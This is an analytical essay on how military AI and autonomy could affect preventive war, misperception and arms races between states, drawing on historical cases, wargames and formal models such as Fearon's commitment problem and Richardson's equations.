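War harms both sides, so both should prefer a deal in which the rising state agrees not to exploit its future strength. But nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. James Fearon and Robert Powell, the political scientists best known for this argument, call this a commitment problem.

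Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a year for two years and nothing after that. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the territory. One state is declining, with a 75 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 40 percent chance next year. If it fights now, it can expect 75 percent of 200, minus 10, or 140. If it waits, the rising state can give it at most 100 this year. Next year it could expect only 40 percent of 100, minus 10, or 30, from a war, so the rising state will offer about 30. Waiting is therefore worth at most 130, and the declining state attacks.

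Both states would do better with a deal that gave the declining state 100 this year and 45 next year. The declining state would get 145 instead of 140, and the rising state would get 55 instead of 40. But next year the rising state would have no reason to give up 45 when 30 would be enough to prevent a war.

If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 60 percent, waiting could be worth up to 150 and a deal would be possible. Powell emphasises that a shift in power must be both large and fast to cause war in this way.

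Promises about military software would be especially hard to check. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that civilian and military AI are so similar and intertwined that inspectors could verify an agreement only by seeing commercial and military secrets (chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, RAND, 2025).

### A window that led to war and one that didn't

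In 1941, Japan's leaders thought their country was stronger than it would ever be again. Japan had begun a secret naval build-up in 1937, and the United States did not respond seriously until 1940, so Japan expected its lead in the Pacific to disappear between 1942 and 1944. The war in Europe had left the British, French and Dutch colonies in Asia poorly defended. The American oil embargo left Japan with enough oil for two years at most. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo feared that Japan would become "a third-class nation after two or three years" if it did nothing.

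The commitment problem made a settlement harder to reach. According to Van Evera, Tojo feared that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack. The shrinking window also made Japan's leaders rush. At one meeting, two cabinet members asked for one more day to think, and Tojo insisted on a decision within two days even if they had to meet all night. The top policy group apparently never seriously discussed whether Japan could win a war against a country with ten times its industrial power.

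In the early 1950s, the United States gained a lead over the Soviet Union that officials expected to lose. It raised its defence spending from $13.1 billion in 1950 to $46.6 billion in 1954, and its policy became more aggressive as its strength grew. In 1950 and 1951, American plans did not call for a general war if the Soviets attacked Berlin, but from 1952 they did. In September 1953, President Eisenhower raised with his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations required them to start a war at the best available moment.

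The United States did not start a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Van Evera notes that American leaders expected their superiority to fade into parity, not inferiority, which is the case in the right-hand column of the table. Soviet policy softened after Stalin died in 1953, so a later war seemed less likely. Officials also expected a preventive war to be very costly and unpopular with allies. The Soviet Union became more cautious while it was weak, as one would expect of a state that thinks it will catch up.

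Van Evera argues that windows or false beliefs about them contributed to nine major wars since 1756. But he chose cases with good records, and two of his three case studies involved very large windows. His cases show that leaders take windows seriously, but not how often a window leads to war. He also thinks leaders imagine windows far more often than they face real ones, and that many preventive wars, perhaps most, were disasters for the states that started them.

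### How long does a lead in military autonomy last?

A state's laboratories may be years ahead of a rival's without giving its army any advantage. In another chapter of the RAND collection, Fearon imagines that AI produces a brilliant way to make drone swarms work. Factories would still have to build the drones, and the military would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use them. The rival might have caught up by then. The shortfall in America's Replicator program suggests that these steps can take longer than governments expect.

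The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how long a lead in fielded weapons lasts. Russia was the first to use large numbers of fibre-optic drones, in the Kursk region in the second half of 2024. The drones helped Russia attack the road that supplied Ukrainian troops there, most of whom withdrew in March 2025. By then several Ukrainian companies were making fibre-optic drones too, so the lead lasted less than a year, though long enough to affect the battle.

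Armies may copy organisations more slowly than weapons. Ukraine's president ordered the creation of a separate drone branch in February 2024, and Russia did not announce that it had formed its own until November 2025.

An enemy can also make a weapon less useful without copying it, as Russia did when it learned to jam the Excalibur shell within about six weeks. Software updates can restore the lost advantage just as quickly, so the lead may switch sides several times before either side could plan a war to exploit it.

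Leads may last longer in peacetime. Russia and Ukraine capture each other's drones every day and lose soldiers if they fail to adapt, whereas a country at peace has fewer captured weapons to study and less reason to hurry. Russia began firing Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukraine in autumn 2022, but the United States did not deploy its own copy, LUCAS, to the Middle East until December 2025. But a state whose weapons are untested in war has less reason to be confident that they will work.

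Some advantages are also harder to copy than a drone's airframe. An army that captures a drone may recover its targeting software, but not the thousands of hours of combat video that engineers used to train it. The drone's original owner can use that video to keep improving the software, so the army that copied it may fall behind again when conditions change.

A lead also has to be visible to tempt anyone. When Hitler took power in 1933, Germany was weaker than Britain and France, which together spent about twice as much on defence. By 1937 Germany was spending about twice as much as the two combined. Britain and France did not attack while they were ahead, and Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, later said that Germany had got through the danger by keeping its opponents guessing about its aims. A state could hide better drone software more easily than a new army. Its rival might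 then not know it was falling behind, or might wrongly believe it was.

Vaynman and Volpe assume that leads in AI will be too short and uncertain to encourage dramatic attempts to change the international order. As evidence, they cite China's rapid progress despite American export controls, using the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek's success shows that China can build competitive models, but not how quickly its military could train thousands of drone crews.

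### Why a short lead can cut both ways

A state with a short lead has little time to use it. If an attack takes eight months to prepare and the lead lasts six, the state will lose its advantage before it can attack. Its relative decline may also be small, because its rival will probably end up about equal to it.

The weaker side has a good reason to wait if it expects to catch up. Its *w* in the rule can even be negative because waiting improves its position. If *w* is −10 in the baseline case, the threshold rises from 40 to 45 percent.

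But the weaker side may also fear that the stronger side will attack before its lead disappears. That fear raises *p*, the weaker side's estimate of the chance of an enemy attack, and may push it to strike first. Van Evera gives the example of Russia, which mobilised so early in the 1914 crisis partly because its leaders knew that Germany was considering a war before Russia finished its arms programme in 1917.

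A short window also leaves less time for diplomacy. From 16 to 18 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, most of Kennedy's advisers found the case for an air attack on the Soviet missiles compelling. They did not develop the idea of a naval quarantine until 19 October, and did not see the potential of the eventual settlement, an American pledge not to invade Cuba, until 26 October. If American leaders had thought they had only three days to act, they might well have bombed Cuba.

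A six-month lead is less useful than a ten-year lead, but a government that wants to use it has to decide much sooner. The danger depends on whether the government can prepare an attack in that time. A drone raid on an airfield might take only a few weeks to prepare if the drones are already in place, while an invasion across the sea would take much longer.

### The sceptical case

RAND's *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025) covers both kinds of window. According to RAND's summary, AI might give a state new opportunities for aggression or make it fear that a rival is about to gain a large advantage. AI might also make aggression cheaper, cause social upheaval that leaders try to deflect by attacking another country, take military action by accident, or give leaders bad advice.

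The researchers think none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and human oversight and crisis-management mechanisms limit the remaining risk. The first two reasons would apply even if one state gained a large lead. Human oversight is a weaker safeguard because governments may give it up to act faster.

Fearon argues that even a large lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match or exceed people at most intellectual tasks, would not make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed state. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion.

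Fearon doubts that AI could make either a disarming strike or a missile defence reliable enough to remove this threat. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right, and nobody could test it beforehand. The victim could also disconnect its command systems from outside networks or smuggle nuclear weapons into the attacker's country. Fearon acknowledges that states might build more weapons or adopt riskier procedures if AI seemed to threaten their ability to retaliate.

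If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that falls behind in military autonomy has much less to fear from the future than Japan did in 1941, so its *w* stays lower. Its rival also has less to gain from attacking while ahead.

The argument is much weaker for states without nuclear weapons and for disputes over territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital. Fearon notes that drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. But he guesses that AI will favour the defence overall.

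Even if this analysis is correct, a leader might attack during a lead too small to justify it. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* argues that wars often begin when an aggressor comes to believe it can win quickly and fairly easily, a belief often based partly on new technology.

### Would states attack each other's AI projects?

A state that fears falling behind could attack its rival's research instead of the rival's army. In his chapter of the RAND collection, Karl Mueller lists possible targets such as laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power stations and researchers. The attacker could use missiles, hackers, saboteurs or assassins.

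Mueller expects small, deniable attacks to be the hardest to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a state that is losing the race, since it might accept damage to its own AI projects if it could do more harm to the leader's. But attacks small enough to hide may have little effect. China's leaders might not want to attack, since they could let American companies make the expensive discoveries and then try to use them better.

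Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* examines whether AGI could tempt states into preventive war. Another version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that the probability of war is low. It finds a preventive attack relatively more likely when a state wants to keep a monopoly on AGI than when it wants to stop a rival from getting one. One possible reason is that a state with a monopoly would know what it had to lose and might have better weapons to protect it.

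A simulation gives some support to the opposite worry, that a state falling behind might attack the leader. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a board game in which players represent governments and other participants in the AI race. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Players don't face the consequences of a real war, so this is weak evidence of how often governments would do the same.

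RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* uses game theory to model the United States and China. In the model, both countries would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons or the possibility of preemptive strikes to the model makes the rivalry worse.

That result depends on sabotage being worthwhile, which other researchers doubt. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which the threat of sabotage would deter any state from trying to dominate others with AI. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. It adds that intelligence about a rival's progress would probably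 be too unreliable to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think the danger comes from the expectation that the first state with AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, so that attacking it would achieve less. If work were spread across more data centres, for example, an attack might delay progress by weeks instead of years.

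Protecting data centres would be expensive, and Mueller warns that private companies may resist paying for it. It could also make a rival less secure. Some strategists have suggested deliberately leaving data centres vulnerable, so that a rival knows it could still stop a project that threatened it. Mueller points out that a state cannot maximise both its own protection and its rival's reassurance.

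## What happens when states misjudge each other's military AI?

A government decides whether to strike or wait based on what it believes about both sides' forces, and it may overrate or underrate its own AI or the enemy's. Suppose a leader expects to lose 20 in a war begun with a first strike, when the real loss would be 40. The leader then acts on a strike threshold of 0.20 instead of 0.40. If the chance of an enemy attack is 30 percent, the leader strikes and loses 40, although waiting would have led to a loss of 30 on average.

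### Four errors

The effect of each error depends on whether the AI helps with attack or defence. In the baseline case, the government loses 40 in a war it starts (*a*), 100 in a war the enemy starts (*b*) and nothing if it waits in peace. The table changes one belief at a time from this baseline. "Attack" means striking out of false confidence, and "panic" means striking out of exaggerated fear.

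| Error | If the AI is for attack | If the AI is for defence |
|---|---|---|
| Overrating one's own | *a* seems to be 20, threshold 0.20: attack | *b* seems to be 60, threshold 0.67: restraint |
| Underrating one's own | *a* seems to be 60, threshold 0.60: restraint | *b* seems to be 160, threshold 0.25: panic |
| Overrating the enemy's | *b* seems to be 160, threshold 0.25: panic | *a* seems to be 60, threshold 0.60: restraint |
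| Underrating the enemy's | *b* seems to be 60, threshold 0.67: restraint | *a* seems to be 20, threshold 0.20: attack |

False confidence and exaggerated fear need different remedies. A state can make itself safer by showing its defences to an enemy that underrates them. But if the enemy already overrates the state's attack drones, showing them off may make the enemy more likely to panic.

Errors that encourage restraint can be useful. Van Evera, in *What Were They Thinking?*, notes that insecure states sometimes avoid wars because they don't know how insecure they are, although he thinks misperceptions more often make war more likely. Even an error that encourages restraint can do harm, since a government that underrates the enemy's drones may leave its aircraft in the open.

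Errors on both sides can rule out a peaceful deal, just as a large first-strike advantage can. If two states each think they have a 65 percent chance of winning, there may be no compromise that both prefer to war. These estimates add up to 130 percent, so at least one must be wrong.

The measured effect of such optimism is fairly small. Chicago Policy Review describes a study that used secret alliances to estimate how far rivals overrated their chances. When the two sides' combined chance of victory rose from 0.8 to 1.3, the likelihood of conflict rose from 2.6 to 3.1 percent. The real effect may be larger, because the data leave out alliances that are still secret.

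### Why is military AI so hard to judge?

Inspectors can count drones as they count tanks, but the count reveals little about how well the drones' software works. Appearances can mislead even experts. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles and guns on deck, while American ships carried theirs inside the hull. The Soviet ships looked more powerful, although the American technology was far better.

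A military can test its own AI, but it cannot fully reproduce a war. Software can fail unpredictably in conditions missing from its training, and a real enemy will try to create such conditions. After Russia adapted its jamming in Ukraine, for example, an estimate of the Excalibur shell's effectiveness based on its early success there would have been more than ten times too high.

Secrecy can also mislead a government about its own forces. Holmes warns that a completely secret weapon may perform badly because its users have never practised with it in realistic conditions. Even in classified American wargames, many players cannot learn what the most secret programmes do. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) reports that one wargamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust", because players have to trust that they exist and will work.

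### What do states hide, and what do they show?

A state could correct an enemy's mistake by revealing what its AI can do, but this might help the enemy defeat it. A new tank still works after the enemy learns about it, but a cyberattack that exploits a flaw in the enemy's missiles may stop working completely, because the enemy can fix the flaw. Keeping the cyberattack secret deters nobody, and if the state announces the capability without proof, the enemy may think it is bluffing.

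Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that states tend to hide a military capability when they have no other way to do the same job and an enemy could easily counter it. States are more willing to reveal a capability that they can replace and an enemy would struggle to counter.

A state's choice to hide or reveal a military capability can change, as it did with American submarine-hunting. In the 1960s the United States hid its ability to track Soviet missile submarines, because it had few other ways to get such good warning of war and expected the Soviets to find a countermeasure. A spy ring led by John Walker, who worked for the US Navy, gave the secret away. The Soviets then built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home. By the 1980s the United States had recovered much of the ability and doubted that the Soviets could build submarines quiet enough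 to escape detection, so its admirals spoke about it openly in Congress.

Revealing a secret during a crisis may achieve little. Austin Long explained in International Security's *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021) that the enemy might back down, fix the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thinks revelations are more useful in peacetime, when they can influence what a rival builds. Jensen, in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, sees more use for them in a crisis. He writes that states might reveal secrets as a substitute for military action, to reduce the risks of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

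If Green and Long are right, states will probably show how many drones they have and hide how the software works. A state that finds a decoy capable of fooling its enemy's targeting software has good reason to keep quiet, since the enemy might fix the problem with an update. It can more safely reveal that its factories make thousands of drones a day. Its rivals will then have a fair idea of how many drones it has but may be badly wrong about how good they are.

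A state can sometimes reveal what a weapon does without revealing how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviets know that its stealth aircraft were effective while apparently feeding them false technical details. In 1988 the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter these aircraft. Horowitz warns in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that sharing technical details about AI to prevent accidents could also help rivals make their own AI more reliable, and therefore more effective.

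### Overconfidence, mistrust and calibration

Horowitz expects militaries' judgment of their own AI to go through three stages. At first, enthusiasm exceeds what the technology can do, and people trust it too much. After accidents and disappointments, they trust it too little, even as it improves. With experience, their expectations come to match what it can do, which he calls calibration.

He thinks overconfidence is the most dangerous stage for two reasons. A military might rely on unreliable software to warn of a nuclear attack, and the officers who should catch its mistakes might stop looking for them. Leaders might also overestimate how much AI had improved their surveillance, and take more chances in a crisis. He cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when misplaced trust in the Patriot air-defence system's ability to identify aircraft led to American missiles hitting friendly planes.

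Mistrust mostly makes a military miss out on useful technology. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading ones, which probably hurt their army's performance. A military that mistrusts good warning software might fail to recognise a false alarm. But Horowitz adds that slightly too little trust may be safer than exactly the right amount, because it keeps people checking.

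Mistrust could be more dangerous than this if a state mistrusts the systems that protect its own forces. A government that wrongly thinks its defences will fail expects to lose more by waiting, which is the panic case in the table.

Horowitz presents the stages as a conceptual model, and his examples cannot show how often militaries follow it. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a period of hype. Calibration may also be hard to maintain, because a major software update can change how a weapon behaves, and soldiers' trust in the old version may not suit the new one.

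The risk also depends on how fast AI improves. If it improves quickly, it may become reliable before militaries depend on it, and if it improves slowly, they may decide it isn't ready. Horowitz thinks the greatest danger is in between, when AI is impressive enough to deploy but still has serious safety problems. Training could help, since he and Lauren Kahn found that people with little knowledge and experience of AI tended to be overconfident about it.

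### The CSIS crisis game

CSIS's 2023 game is the best direct test of how uncertainty about an enemy's AI affects a crisis. It had 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally, Orange State, had a maritime dispute with Purple State, another nuclear power. The organisers randomly divided the players into two groups with identical information, except that only one group knew how advanced Purple's AI was.

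The organisers had scripted Purple's moves so that it escalated regardless of what the players did. The game began with a crisis, in which each player chose three responses from a list of 24. Purple then fired missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four Green advisers. Finally, Purple launched conventional attacks across the region, hitting Green's airfields, intelligence satellites and early-warning radars.

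| What CSIS compared | Did the groups differ significantly? |
|---|---|
| Mix of diplomatic, economic, military and information measures in the crisis | No |
| How forceful those measures were | No |
| Which part of Purple's military network to attack | No |
| Expected risk of nuclear escalation after the limited strike | No |
| Expected risk of nuclear escalation after the wider attack | No |
| Force of the conventional response to the wider attack | Yes, stronger when Purple's AI was unknown |

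Players who knew about Purple's AI responded to the wider attack with limited strikes, hoping to leave Purple a way out. Players who didn't know about it used more force, though not nuclear weapons. They argued that escalating was the best way to end the fighting and make up for what they didn't know.

The groups also differed somewhat in the opening crisis. Players who knew about Purple's AI chose the mildest measures ten times, compared with four times in the other group. Players who did not know favoured medium-strength measures that would test Purple's abilities and resolve. They also wanted more diplomacy and surveillance, even though surveillance aircraft might alarm Purple.

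The game gives limited support to the claim that uncertainty about AI causes escalation. The only significant difference appeared once both sides were at war, and it could be due to chance. If uncertainty had no effect and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant difference at the usual 5 percent level would still be about 26 percent. The players also discussed the crisis in their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several choices.

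The lack of other differences is weak evidence too, because a game with 29 players can easily miss a moderate effect. CSIS concluded that "AI/ML does not pose risks on its own", which goes beyond what it tested. Both groups faced an enemy with AI, so the game could not show what would have happened if the enemy had no AI. Purple always attacked first, so the players never had to decide whether to preempt. CSIS called for more players, more non-Americans and more variation in the enemy's level of AI.

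### Can AI destabilise without working?

Geist and Lohn argued in 2018 that AI's effect on nuclear strategy depends at least as much on what adversaries think it can do as on what it can really do. Their warning about tracking systems that frighten rivals without working was part of this argument.

Their main example is Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone with a huge nuclear warhead that Russia revealed in 2015. Geist and Lohn thought Russia probably meant it as a last-resort way to retaliate, because it worried about American missile defences and American forces' ability to destroy its missiles. Many Western observers saw it as a doomsday weapon. Russia's fear, exaggerated or not, had produced a weapon that frightened others, and the same fear seemed to be pushing Russia towards launching its silo-based missiles during an attack rather than after it.

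This was an interpretation of Russian motives, informed by workshops of 15 to 19 people, not a test. Later wargames have given it mixed support. In the CSIS game, uncertainty about Purple's AI did not significantly change how players rated the nuclear risk. In the larger games on hacking nuclear command systems, overconfidence was a greater danger than fear.

There is more evidence that such fears affect what states build. Russia kept developing Poseidon, and SIPRI's researchers think fear of American conventional forces probably contributed to China's nuclear build-up. But AI is only part of what worries both countries, so it is hard to say how much of this a false belief about AI could explain.

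### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans were badly wrong in believing that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviets announced a successful test in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the belief by claiming that his country was turning out missiles "like sausages", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

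American intelligence had little evidence to contradict him. Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* describes a 1960 estimate in which the US Army and Navy expected about 50 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, while the Air Force, which stood to gain most from a larger American missile programme, expected about 200. A later estimate from the State Department's archive put the final deployment of the first Soviet intercontinental missile at four launchers.

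Failing to find missiles did not disprove the missile gap, because they might have been somewhere analysts had not looked. Satellites solved most of this problem. The first successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, also reported that Khrushchev was bluffing. The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961) lowered the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force still estimated about 50.

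In the table's terms, the Americans had overrated the enemy's ability to attack, but they responded by spending money on weapons rather than striking in panic. Bird and Bird write that the government began or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Marine Corps University's *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* adds that the myth worsened tensions and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe.

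Correcting the error did not immediately make the world safer. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defence secretary, revealed in a public speech that the United States was ahead. He explained in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that the speech was partly meant to convince the Soviets that the United States would stand firm over Berlin. Khrushchev had always known he was behind, but he could no longer bluff. A year later he put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for this weakness.

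A similar error about military AI could last longer. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because launchers were large and stayed in one place. Satellites can photograph a drone factory, but they can't show the software that selects the drones' targets. Captured drones and combat results are better evidence, but they are usually available only after a war has begun.

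## Does software make arms races harder to stop?

A government that cannot tell how good its rival's software is may keep improving its own to be safe, and the rival may do the same. Whether the race settles down depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, how much the cost burdens it, and whether they can agree on limits they can verify.

### Numbers or quality?

States can race by building more weapons or by building better ones. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, argued that a race in numbers is more likely to end in war than a race in quality, because it demands more money and soldiers every year until one side can no longer bear the strain. In a race in quality, each new weapon makes the old ones less useful, so a country that is behind in numbers can start again on nearly equal terms.

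His best example is the naval race between France and Britain. In 1852 Britain had 73 large sailing warships to France's 45. France then concentrated on steam, and by 1858 each country had 29 large steam-powered warships. France also moved first with ironclads. In May 1861 it had 15 built or under construction, while Britain had 7. But Britain had more industry, and by 1866 it led by 19 to 13. The race gradually ended without a war.

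When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the essay in 1987, its editors classified the 12 races on Huntington's list that were already over:

| Kind of race | Ended in war | Ended in arms control | Petered out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Quality, or both | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The pattern fits Huntington's argument, but there are only 12 cases. If the kind of race made no difference, chance would still put at least four of the five races that ended in war in the top row about 12 percent of the time. Four of those five ended in the same war, the Second World War.

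Huntington thought the danger of war was greatest at the start of an arms race, before either side knew how the other would respond. The races that ended in war lasted about 5 years on average, and those that ended without war lasted about 20. But war also cuts a race short, so these averages would differ even if the danger stayed constant throughout a race.

A race in military software is mostly about quality, so by Huntington's reasoning it should be fairly safe. But his cases involved ships that took years to build. The British navy's traditional policy was never to introduce a ship that made its own fleet obsolete, and to catch up quickly if another navy did. This worked against France's ironclads because Britain learned of them while most were still unfinished. A government that cannot see a rival's software improving has less reason to let the rival innovate first.

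### When does a race settle down?

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, wrote the best-known model of an arms race. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out its two equations:

*dx/dt* = *ky* − *αx* + *g*

*dy/dt* = *lx* − *βy* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two countries' levels of arms. The reaction rates *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country responds to the other's arms. The burden rates *α* and *β* measure how strongly the cost of each country's own arms slows its buildup. The constants *g* and *h* represent grievances, which lead a country to arm even if its rival has no weapons.

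The race settles only if the product of the burden rates exceeds the product of the reaction rates (*αβ* > *kl*). The table uses a burden rate of 0.6 a year and a grievance of 1 for both countries.

| Each side's reaction rate | Product of burden rates | Product of reaction rates | Level at which each side's arms settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 20 |
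| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.49 | Never |

A stable race can still be expensive. Raising the reaction rates from 0.5 to 0.55 leaves the race stable but doubles the weapons each side ends up with.

Speed alone does not determine whether a race is stable. If all four rates in the second row were ten times higher, the products would be 36 and 25, and the race would still settle, but it would close half the remaining gap every eight months instead of every seven years. An unstable race would also run ten times as fast.

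Richardson called his equations a description of "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. That spending grew exponentially, as it would in an unstable arms race. But domestic pressures, such as arms companies seeking contracts, can also make spending grow exponentially, even if neither country is watching the other.

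Smith reports that most surveys have since found little evidence of stable Richardson-type equations in military spending. India and Pakistan seemed to be an exception from 1962 until about 1997, when the pattern broke down around the time both countries became nuclear powers. Others reject the idea of action and reaction more broadly. NIPP (2021), a paper from the US National Institute for Public Policy, argues that Cold War history contradicts the belief that American actions drove the arms race.

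The equations are therefore poor for forecasting but more useful for working out which features of software would make an arms race harder to stop if governments do react to each other.

### What software changes

An army can copy an improved targeting program onto 10,000 drones for almost nothing, which reduces the burden that would normally slow the race. If cheap copying lowered both sides' burden rates from 0.6 to 0.4 while their reaction rates stayed at 0.5, the product of the burden rates would fall from 0.36 to 0.16. That is below the product of the reaction rates, 0.25, so a stable race would become unstable. Some of the burden would remain, because the drones still cost money, as do the engineers and computers needed to improve the program.

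A government that cannot inspect its rival's software may assume the worst. If it reacts as though the rival's drones were 50 percent better than they are, its reaction rate rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Even if the rival's rate stays at 0.5, the product of the two rates is then 0.375, slightly above the stability threshold of 0.36, so one side's overestimate is enough to make the race unstable.

Military software can change every week, but budgets usually change once a year. The arms race equations leave out this lag, because they assume that the burden of a country's arms restrains its buildup immediately. With burden rates of 0.6 a year and reaction rates of 0.5, the race stays stable if the burden takes effect up to about 1.8 years late. With a longer delay, both sides overshoot, cut back too far and overshoot again, by more each time. If all the rates are ten times higher, the longest delay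 that keeps the race stable falls to about nine weeks. A faster race can therefore become unstable if the institutions that pay for it do not speed up too.

**Civilian origins.** Much of the technology comes from companies that would develop it anyway. Altmann and Sauer gave the example of lidar, a laser sensor for self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from tens of thousands of dollars to a few hundred. A military agreement would not stop this progress, so both sides would keep getting better components even if they wanted to pause.

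Altmann and Sauer argued that a lead in military autonomy would not last because software is easy to copy and vulnerable to hackers. This could slow an arms race, since a government gains less from an invention that its rival will soon have. It could also speed the race up, because the leader has to keep inventing to stay ahead.

Theft may help less than they expected. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to helping hackers steal files on US military aircraft. Yet Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2019 that modern weapons have become too complex to reproduce from stolen designs alone, because much of the necessary knowledge comes from experience building them. Their argument applies better to a stealth fighter than to a small drone.

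An arms race can involve more than two countries. Suppose three countries each have a burden rate of 0.6 and react to each of the other two at a rate of 0.35. Any pair alone would be stable, because the product of their burden rates (0.36) is greater than the product of their reaction rates (about 0.12). But when all three race, each country reacts to its rivals at a combined rate of 0.7, which exceeds its burden rate, so the race never settles. An agreement between the United States and China could fail for this reason if both were still reacting to Russia.

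### Was the 2017 forecast right?

Altmann and Sauer predicted in 2017 that autonomous weapons would spread easily and could well set off a destabilising arms race. Autonomous weapons can be built mostly from parts that anyone can buy, whereas nuclear weapons require rare materials and a huge state effort. If one leading country deployed autonomous weapons, others would probably follow, and poorer states and perhaps armed groups could build crude versions with 2017 technology. They noted that the number of countries developing armed drones had grown from two in 2001 to ten in 2016.

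The forecast about spread has held up well. Dozens of countries now have armed drones. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports growing alarm over the use of lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Their use in Sudan, one of the world's poorest countries, supports the point about low barriers. But a person still chooses the target for many of these weapons, so their spread does not show that machines able to pick their own targets in varied surroundings are as common.

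Technology has also spread in ways that are hard to describe as followers copying leaders. Russia and the United States both copied the Shahed drone from Iran, whose economy is far smaller than America's.

The evidence for an arms race is more mixed. Russia and Ukraine copy and counter each other's drones within months, but they are at war, and Huntington's definition covers only peacetime. The best peacetime candidate is the rivalry between the United States and China.

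### Are the United States and China racing?

The United States and China both say they want more autonomous forces, and the United States has said that some of its efforts, such as the Replicator program, are partly a response to China. In 2016 Robert Work, then the US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would not give machines authority to kill except where people were too slow to react. But, as Altmann and Sauer recount, he added that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are" and would have to decide how to compete. A government can reason this way about a rival's intentions before the rival has deployed anything.

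American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive updated in January 2023 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use. A Pentagon AI strategy from January 2026 calls for the military to be able to use the newest commercial models within 30 days of release, and treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned AI.

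China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards "informationized" warfare and that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon. Chinese military writers use "intelligent warfare" to mean war in which AI plays a central part. In 2018 China told the UN it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. Its definition covered only weapons that nobody could switch off once started, and few armies would want such weapons.

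The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that the United States spent $997 billion on its military in 2024 and China $314 billion. That was about 3.4 percent of US GDP and 1.7 percent of China's, compared with more than 10 percent for the United States in 1953. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, a small part of its budget of about $1 trillion. China publishes no comparable figure. In Richardson's terms, cost does not yet restrain the two countries much, since either could spend several times more on autonomy without straining its economy.

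Total spending does not look like a runaway race, though. China's announced defence budget has grown by about 7 percent a year since 2022, whatever the United States did. Such steady growth suggests long-term planning at least as much as reaction to US moves. But a race in software might not show up in the totals, because private companies pay for much of the research and a better program need not cost more than the one it replaces.

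### Do arms races lead to war?

In a study published in 1979, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. He used the growth of both sides' military spending to decide which disputes followed an arms race. Of the 28 that did, 23 led to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

Critics objected that Wallace had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of countries that fought. In 1983, Paul Diehl tried to correct this by combining some of the overlapping disputes. He also counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by an average of at least 8 percent a year for three years.

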